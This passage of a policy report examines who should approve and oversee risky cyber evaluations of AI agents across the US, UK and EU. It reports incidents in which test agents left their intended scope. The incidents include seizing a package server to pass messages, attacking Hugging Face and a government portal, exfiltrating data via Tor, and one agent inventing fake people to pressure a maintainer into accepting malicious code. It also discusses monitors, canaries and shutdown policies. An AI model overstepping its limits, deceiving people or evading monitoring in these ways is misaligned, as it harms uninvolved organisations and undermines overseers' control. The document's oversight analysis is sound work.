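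A developer could also use the same examination as an excuse to exclude a critic. RUSI's first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. A developer that published its security requirements and gave rejected applicants written reasons would be easier to trust on this point.

### Why developers want to keep the decision

Case-by-case licensing would be very slow. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs. If an official spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them all would take about 23,500 hours, or roughly 13 years for one full-time person. Other developers also run large numbers of tests, and they change their models and scaffolds between tests.

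This is a good argument against licensing every run, but outsiders could still approve each exercise, because many runs repeat the same one. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, and in four of them the model attacked the same company after the same error in naming a fictional target. One outside check of that exercise would have covered all four runs.

Developers also know their systems better than an outsider does, because they have seen how a model behaves in training and know which parts of their network matter. An official reading an application might have approved OpenAI's package server without realising that agents could pass messages through it.

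However, useful knowledge does not always reach the person who decides, and it may not have at OpenAI in July. An outside approver would have had the same problem, but might have asked for the June incident report before agreeing to a restart.

Any delay also harms defenders, because banks and hospitals need to know what new models can do before criminals have them. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, raised a related concern about legislation at a House hearing on 2 December. He asked how useful a rule would be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

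The length of the delay matters, though. A six-month queue for a licence would harm defenders, but checking that a test machine is offline takes minutes. Anthropic accepted a pause of several weeks when it thought the reasons were good enough, which suggests a review of a few days would be bearable for the riskiest tests.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

A developer gains a great deal from a cyber evaluation, but if the model escapes, much of the harm falls on companies that had no part in the test. Even an honest and competent developer may therefore accept more risk than those companies would.

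Time pressure makes this worse because, when a release depends on test results, spending a week rebuilding a test environment may delay sales by a week. The people approving the test may know that colleagues are waiting and competitors are close. Public accounts do not show that commercial pressure caused any of the 2026 incidents, but an approver with no stake in the results might have waited longer before restarting OpenAI's tests in July.

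A private evaluator is in a similar position because its client is usually the developer, which can take the next contract elsewhere. An evaluator that refuses a dangerous test or insists on a slow inspection risks losing the work to a less careful firm. Serving several developers makes it less dependent on any one of them, but it also means that the evaluator's mistakes can affect more developers, as the Irregular cases showed.

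Companies have some reasons to be careful, since an escape is embarrassing and may bring lawsuits. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work in August, which must have slowed its products, but it did so only after the incidents. Fear of embarrassment can also make a company slow to tell anyone about an incident. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and confirmed it in September. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that, according to the Australian prime minister, the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

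Even some developers accept that their own judgement is not enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The blogger thezvi quotes the remark with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Approving a facility or a class of tests

An outside body could inspect a test facility once and then let the company approve ordinary tests there. Britain regulates laboratory work with genetically modified organisms roughly this way. A laboratory notifies the regulator of its premises before starting work. Low-risk work can then go ahead with little further paperwork, but work in the two most dangerous classes needs the regulator's consent.

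For cyber evaluations, the lowest class could be tests on ranges that an inspector has found to be properly isolated. The company could run thousands of these, with the model's filters on or off. A higher class would cover any test that combined lowered safeguards with a route to the outside world, even an indirect one such as OpenAI's package server. An independent reviewer would have to approve each design in this class, though not each run. Tests on a working network would need both the reviewer's approval and the network owner's consent.

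An approval should lapse when the facts behind it change. A much more capable model or a new internet connection would require another review of the barriers. Any breach of containment should suspend the approval until an outside reviewer has examined the repair. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have resumed its tests on 7 July on its own authority.

The Irregular incidents are an even better argument for inspecting facilities. A single competent inspection could have protected outsiders from several developers' models and would have been cheaper than asking each developer to inspect Irregular separately.

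A network that is closed during an inspection may be open a few days later, so the company would still need an automatic check before each run. CAISSI is also short of staff to carry out inspections. But there are far fewer test facilities than tests, and private inspectors could do much of the work if CAISSI published the standard and checked a sample of their reports.

### The White House Accord

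In September 2026 the Trump administration chose a lighter arrangement, in which each developer polices itself and hires an auditor to check that it does. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

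The Accord sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that "models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

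Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the agreed dates.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 |
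| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Four weeks is enough time to hire an auditor, but not for the auditor to examine much. The first useful evidence will probably come in 2027, when the auditors will have had time to look at how the companies contain their models.

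In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the approach as light regulation. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summarises the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord's wording about unintended hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents, and an auditor could use it to request test plans and network logs. But under the Accord, the auditor assesses controls and does not approve tests before they start. Even as a moral commitment, the Accord binds only the companies that signed it, and Irregular, a private evaluator, did not sign.

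The auditors may also work to different standards. The Accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to write standards and best practices. They have the expertise to do this well, but they also have an interest in setting standards they can easily meet. Senator Hawley told a hearing the day after the signing that he opposed letting AI companies write regulations, according to MeriTalk. The Accord does say it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

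### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An auditor who visits occasionally will miss decisions made between visits. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

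Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Thezvi complains that this falls short of the access Amodei promised. The exclusions would matter little to someone reviewing a cyber test, who needs to see the network plan, the model's instructions and the record of earlier incidents, but seldom needs to know how the model is built.

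Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier learn more and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

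These are rights to inspect and publish. Adding the power to stop a dangerous run would be a significant change that neither side may want. Anthropic would give outsiders control over its schedule, and METR would become partly responsible for every test it allowed. A more modest step would be to show the evaluators each high-risk plan a few days ahead and record any objections. A manager could overrule them, but would know that METR might publish the disagreement after an accident.

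### Are the auditors too few and too close?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that Anthropic has too few embedded evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the number to grow as the models become more capable.

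METR has some money to expand. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, though this also has to pay for its research and incident investigations. Skilled people may be harder to find than money, since developers are trying to hire them too. Krell is probably right about a full audit, but reviewing only the most dangerous cyber tests would be a much smaller job, and six people might manage it if the company sent them the plans in time.

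The complaint that evaluators are too close to developers is harder to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish. The companies worried that trade secrets would leak, but the same information can be important for judging a model's risks. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also soften its criticism without being asked.

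METR called for better terms the day before Anthropic announced the arrangement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful for checking test approvals, because an engineer who thought a restart was rash might not say so in front of a manager.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* also reports that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team works apart from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues cannot see its work. METR was also not paid for its review of the Hugging Face attack, which makes it hard to dismiss METR as a paid ally of the industry.

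John Strand, who owns the testing firm Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. It is better than relying on a company's word alone. But Anthropic still picked the auditor and set the terms, whereas a bank cannot choose its supervisor. Letting a public body appoint the auditor, or select one from an approved list, would remove much of this problem, even if the developer still paid.

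### Insurance and liability

An insurer that had to cover the losses if a model escaped would want to inspect the test environment, and could charge more for a test with the filters off. It might be stricter than an auditor, who normally gets paid whether or not the model escapes.

However, the premium would reflect only the losses the company was legally required to pay. Victims of an accidental intrusion may struggle to recover their costs in court, so a rational insurer might charge a low premium and do little inspection. Insurers would also have few past incidents to estimate the risk from, and they would worry about one faulty environment causing claims against several developers at once.

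Compulsory insurance would probably change a small evaluator's behaviour more than a large developer's. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for most accidents itself, but a small testing firm might go bankrupt after one serious claim and leave the victim with nothing. Insurance would at least guarantee the victim some compensation.

In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He also argues that obeying a safety law should not protect them from such claims. This would give developers and evaluators a strong reason to write clearer contracts, since a court would look at which of them had failed to check the connection.

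### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the AI frontier as a whole. He presents Anthropic's recent actions as a first step towards following these principles voluntarily. He thinks states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

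Thezvi supports the plan but doubts that its audits would constrain companies. A company that wanted to mislead an auditor could write a risk report that met the rules but revealed little. He says that Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, alongside the policy it actually follows. The objection is weaker for containment, because an auditor can test an isolated network directly instead of relying on the company's description. A law based on Amodei's outline would therefore do more for test safety if it required such inspections as well as written reports.

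### A federal investigator

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a government board, rather than the companies, to investigate serious accidents. His Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, announced on 24 September 2026, would create a five-member board appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three members from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers and forensic experts. Johnson notes that the companies currently control the scope, terms and length of outside reviews.

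According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would publish its findings but would not assign legal fault. Governments investigate air accidents in a similar way, which has the same advantage that people may speak more freely when the investigator is not building a case against them. The bill also covers near misses and would set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting them. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory would have been a good candidate for such a report, since it came days before the attack on Hugging Face.

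The bill's coverage may be too narrow, since it concentrates on federal systems and others that support critical infrastructure. An attack on an ordinary software company might not qualify. The board would also act only after the damage was done. It could still help approvers by publishing what went wrong in one company's tests, so that other approvers would not have to wait for a voluntary disclosure.

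A separate House bill would put a similar board inside CISA. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and could not regulate or enforce. The bill's bipartisan sponsorship may help it, but the board would depend on an agency that is already short of staff.

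Other lawmakers want rules that apply before an accident. In November three House members from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. If it becomes law, it will matter much more whether those frameworks cover the danger of a test.

At the December hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, urged Congress to use existing laws first. Like the critics of self-approval, he attributed the incidents to human decisions. People designed the sandboxes and started the runs, he said, and the law can require them to take reasonable care. That would punish a careless approval after the fact, without giving anyone outside the company a chance to question it first.

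Democrats on the committee promised investigations and new rules once the next Congress meets in January 2027. Neither bill to create an investigative board had become law by early December, and both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them.

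## Who holds the authority in the United Kingdom and the European Union?

Britain tests frontier models through AISI, a civilian institute with no legal powers. The European Union has a civilian regulator that can demand access to a model. Neither body can permit a test on the network of a company that has not agreed to it. In Britain, that permission requires state authority, and in the EU it depends on the law of each member state.

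### AISI, the NCSC and the National Cyber Force

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. Parliament has never passed a law setting up AISI or giving it powers, so the institute relies on agreements with developers.

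The NCSC gives defensive advice to businesses and government, but it is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency and the NSA's closest counterpart. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence jointly run the National Cyber Force, which dates from 2020 and carries out offensive operations against hostile states, terrorists and criminals.

Britain keeps its cyber defenders and attackers close together, much as the United States does at the NSA, but AISI, which evaluates AI models, is separate from them. It has no spying operation that would benefit from keeping a finding secret.

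The separation is incomplete, though. AISI builds its harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that AISI also works closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). GCHQ, which runs Britain's equivalent of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, probably learns much of what AISI finds.

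### Who approves AISI's tests?

AISI designs and runs its own evaluations. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early AISI post, describes three tiers of testing. Quick automated tests come first, and surprising results lead to expert work that can take several weeks. The tiers are based on how much effort a test needs rather than how much damage it could do if it went wrong.

Public documents do not name anyone who approves a cyber test. The best evidence of how AISI makes the decision is its report on its July 2026 tests, in which agents with open internet access acted against outsiders. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". That sounds like a standing permission, which a researcher, the director or a minister could have given.

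AISI gave agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, although it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The agents most able to attack someone therefore had the least restricted access. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

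A closer review of the test plan might also have caught a mistake in the instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could only solve the task by going beyond its intended scope. AISI now checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. This check would have helped, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and the institute ended every run within an hour. AISI could have stopped the test at any time, but no monitor was checking the agents for this kind of behaviour.

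Outside scrutiny of AISI is thin. The institute said it intended to have METR review the incident, but had not settled the scope when it published its report. Parliament has struggled to question it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to AISI's director in September that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that month about the Hugging Face attack, but she asked nothing about AISI's own incident in her published letter (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*).

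The 2026 Budget provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If ministers keep the unit separate from AISI, it could investigate the government's own tests as well as those run by companies.

### What the Computer Misuse Act forbids

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is Britain's main hacking law. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if they make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. They need consent from someone entitled to control that access. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act covers a tester in Britain who attacks a computer abroad and a foreign tester who attacks one in Britain.

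Section 3 covers impairing a computer, for example by making it unreliable or blocking access to its data. Recklessness about the impairment is enough for a conviction, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

The Act allows conduct that another law authorises, which is how the police and intelligence agencies can hack lawfully. No such law covers AISI, so its staff need the owner's consent like anyone else.

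Accidents raise the same difficulty as under the American statute, because section 1 requires the access to be intentional. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that nobody appears to have intended the access. The firm sees a possible gap in the law and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offence.

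The government can consent to tests of its own systems. In October, Narayan said that he and two other ministers would lead urgent work using frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems. Earlier internal exercises had found more than 400 software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The public knows which ministers are answerable for this work, but knows less about who is answerable for AISI's evaluations. But checking code for flaws is much less risky than letting an agent attack a working service, so ministers' backing for the programme should not count as approval for every test.

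### The proposed defence for researchers

British security researchers have campaigned for years for a legal defence, which would protect someone who breaks the letter of the Act for a good reason. In February 2026 the Conservative opposition proposed requiring the government to review whether such a defence is needed (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026)). The government announced in May that it would amend the Act.

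The UK's proposed legal defence for security researchers is narrow, according to people briefed on the plan who spoke to The Record for *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. It would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not check whether it was real. They would also need to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people have.

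The proposed defence would do almost nothing for offensive cyber evaluations. Evaluators want to know whether a model can exploit a flaw, but the defence would stop applying once the model found one. Accredited researchers would also have to carry out tests personally, and the proposals do not address whether an AI agent's work could count.

The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. That is a fair concern, but the current alternative is informal assurance. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network told The Record that a senior police officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. A company would struggle to buy insurance based on such an assurance. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposals.

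### Warrants for hacking

Two main statutes let British agencies enter a computer without its owner's consent. One, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, covers "equipment interference", which is hacking to obtain communications or other information. An intelligence agency needs a warrant for this if the hacking would otherwise break the Computer Misuse Act and has a connection with the British Islands. That connection exists if the operator is working from Britain, even if the target is in another country.

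A secretary of state must decide that the interference is necessary, usually for national security or to fight serious crime, and proportionate to its aim. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that decision, and the warrant normally cannot take effect without the judge's approval. This procedure is often called the double lock. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant first, but the judge must decide whether to approve it within three working days.

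The Intelligence Services Act 1994 covers other kinds of interference, including operations to disrupt a system. Section 7 lets a secretary of state authorise GCHQ or MI6, the foreign intelligence service, to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful in Britain. One authorisation can cover a class of acts and last six months. No Judicial Commissioner approves it beforehand, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the oversight body, reviews how agencies use these powers.

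| Purpose | Statute | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency collects information from a computer, with a link to Britain | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Secretary of state and Judicial Commissioner |
| The police do so to investigate serious crime | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Senior officer and Judicial Commissioner |
| GCHQ disrupts a computer abroad | Intelligence Services Act 1994 | Secretary of state |

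A National Cyber Force operation could rely on these statutes or, if it is purely military, on the government's older prerogative power to use the armed forces. An operation that disrupts a foreign server can therefore be subject to less judicial control than one that only copies its files, although the disruption may do more harm.

Section 101 of the 2016 Act allows a warrant to cover equipment used to "test, maintain or develop capabilities" for this kind of hacking. GCHQ could therefore ask for a warrant to try out an AI agent that it might later use to collect intelligence. No US statute so plainly mentions testing as a reason to enter someone else's computer.

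A minister could still approve only a test that is necessary on one of the permitted grounds, and must consider whether other means could reasonably achieve the same result. A closed range would often be the obvious alternative. The capability must also be for obtaining information, so the provision is much better suited to a tool that GCHQ wants to use than to a commercial product that AISI wants to assess. AISI cannot apply for a warrant. GCHQ can get others to help carry one out, but having AISI's staff work on GCHQ's operations would weaken the separation that makes AISI useful.

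### Should testing before release be a legal duty?

AISI sees models before release because developers choose to share them. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords pointed out that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the peer asked for a law letting AISI delay or prevent launches.

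Narayan defended the voluntary system before MPs on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had earned this access through AISI's expertise. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law. He did not rule out legislation but wanted any change judged by whether it improved on this access.

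Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, replied that access was not enough. AISI had been unable to verify whether GPT-5.5's final configuration was effective, and its results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim and came from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models. When Maynard asked whether Britain could stop a release, Narayan conceded that it could not, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either.

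Narayan's argument looked weaker by the autumn. According to press reports in September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. AISI confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's expertise had not changed in those weeks, so expertise alone evidently does not secure access. A British statute might not have secured it either, because an American company would probably obey its own government first.

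Byrne's committee, since renamed to include innovation and science, wants a much stronger system. The Society for Computers & Law summarises the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security bill*. The committee proposes legal powers to obtain models, as well as a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or ban a release. Ministers would decide what level of risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

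The regulator could also pause high-risk training and testing. This power is unusual because it addresses the danger of the tests themselves, while most of the British debate is about whether a finished model should reach the public. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI would also help, because AISI runs some of the tests that the regulator might want to pause. The summary does not mention permission to test other people's networks.

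Some peers have tried to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about essential services and their suppliers, as a quicker route. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI and cited the Hugging Face attack among his reasons (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). On 19 October the government put forward its own amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in later regulations (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The bill was due for a major vote on 24 November (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

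Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, said the plans Narayan had announced a week before that amendment contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also worried that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, as victims of incidents, and not to AI companies. If so, a company running a dangerous test would have no duty to report a near miss.

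A law on testing would also have to define what the government tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) asks whether testing would cover only the base model or an agent with tools, login details and network access. Testing only the base model would miss much of what made the July incidents possible.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU already requires testing by law. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models as having systemic risk.

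Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, lists offensive cyber ability among the risks to assess and generally calls for outside evaluators to take part.

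The Commission can check the results. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If the risk is serious, the Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

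These powers mostly cover models on the European market. It is much harder for the Commission to apply them to a research model that a company uses only in its American offices, such as one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

### Does the Act allow a test on someone else's system?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test their models but gives them no right to enter a third party's computers. Article 92 gives the Commission access to the model but not to a potential victim's network. If the Commission hired experts to test a model's hacking ability, those experts would need the same permissions as a private firm.

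The Act has a procedure for approving some real-world tests, but only for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The tester sends a plan to a national authority and normally needs participants' informed consent. The procedure was not designed for hacking agents. EU financial law sometimes requires supervised attacks on banks, in which the bank itself takes part, and these are a closer precedent.

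A separate EU directive from 2013 requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access computer systems "without right", at least in cases that are not minor. Access is "without right" if neither the owner nor another rights holder authorised it, or if national law does not permit it. The power to act without an owner's consent therefore has to come from national law.

Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act does not affect national powers in this area. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a French or German intelligence agency tried a model against a foreign target, the agency would follow its own country's rules, and the Commission could neither approve nor forbid the operation under the Act.

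### How the three systems compare

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads government testing? | The NSA for the classified benchmark, CAISSI for unclassified work | AISI, a civilian body, with advice from the NCSC | The Commission's AI Office, a civilian regulator |
| Must developers give access? | No, but the government can press them | No | Yes, if the Commission demands it under the Act |
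| Does a judge approve action without the owner's consent? | Usually for the FBI, but not for a foreign military operation | Yes for most hacking to collect information, but not for disruption abroad | National law decides |

By choosing a civilian lead, Britain avoids much of the NSA's conflict of interest while still giving evaluators advice from people who know how real attackers work. The EU's AI Office is further removed from intelligence agencies, but it has none of its own and depends on what member states choose to share. Its evaluators may therefore find it harder to judge whether a model's new method of attack would help an experienced adversary.

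Britain was testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements before the Commission could fine anyone. A legal duty has the advantage that a developer cannot withdraw when it dislikes the results. Neither approach fully protects foreign testers from US export controls. If the US government used them to keep a model from foreigners, as it did in June, the Commission could fine the developer but could not make the export lawful.

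Britain differs most from the United States in requiring judicial approval. An American military operation in a foreign network can go ahead on the defence secretary's authority, whereas a GCHQ team in Britain needs approval from both a minister and a judge to collect information from the same network. Some European countries have similar checks. In the Netherlands, for example, an independent board normally reviews a minister's permission for an intelligence agency to hack, and most of the board's members must have been judges.

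Judicial Commissioners may need technical help with AI agents, as American judges may when they approve FBI hacking. The Commissioners review the minister's reasons and do not run a separate technical investigation, so they rely on the application for an explanation of how an agent differs from an ordinary hacking tool.

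## What steps should an evaluation team complete before, during and after a test?

An approver, whether an executive or a judge, mostly has to rely on what the evaluation team provides. The most detailed official advice on preparing for a risky test is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (16 October 2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover incident handling, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They do not give anyone permission to enter another organisation's systems, but several concern decisions that somebody has to make before an agent starts, while it runs and before it restarts.

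| Stage | Practices | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | What may the agent do, and is the risk acceptable? |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | What counts as leaving the scope? |
| Respond | 5. Keeping evidence; 6. Shutdown | When does a run stop, and which other runs stop with it? |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | May the agent start again? |
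| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Who hears about it, and when? |

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. It need not affect an outsider. OpenAI's agents took over the company's package server in June, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and that takeover alone would have qualified. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

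The definition excludes actions caused by a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants for an agent to read and obey. The exclusion is reasonable for classifying incidents, because the attacker gave the instruction. But a team should still stop a run if an injection hijacks the agent, because the agent can do just as much damage.

### Who accepts the risk?

Under the October guidance, senior leadership decides whether a test can start, once a structured risk assessment is complete. According to National Law Review, one assessment can cover several runs. This makes the advice workable for developers that do thousands of runs, but the assessment should state what those runs have in common and when it expires. AISI's standing acceptance of internet access shows the risk of not setting an expiry date.

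*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also asks executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting work. The guidance would still allow an executive who badly needs the results to sign off. A careful company would give that job to someone outside the team waiting for the results.

OpenAI has since said, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The company also says it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a board committee. That wording would allow a risky test to go ahead without reaching either body.

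Before agents run again after an incident, the team should rebuild the affected systems from clean copies, fix or report the flaws the agents used, and confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work. It should also verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The organisation should then record its decision on restarting and the remaining risk.

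If OpenAI had followed these steps in July, a replay would not have revealed the second flaw. But someone would have had to write a statement of the remaining risk, and an executive might have hesitated to sign it.

### Scope, monitoring and shutdown

The agencies advise operators to give agents clear instructions about the task, its limits and any rules of engagement. But instructions are not enough, and the agencies tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit weak points. They recommend restricting network access to a short list of approved destinations and planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent strays.

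A shutdown policy specifies in advance what will end a run. According to The Vanguard USA, it should cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. A broken monitor would therefore end a run even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The agencies also advise pausing similar agents because they might share the fault.

Switching off one machine may not be enough to stop an agent, so the team may also have to cancel every password and key the agent could have used. Participants at a NIST workshop in May noted that agents often have access to several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

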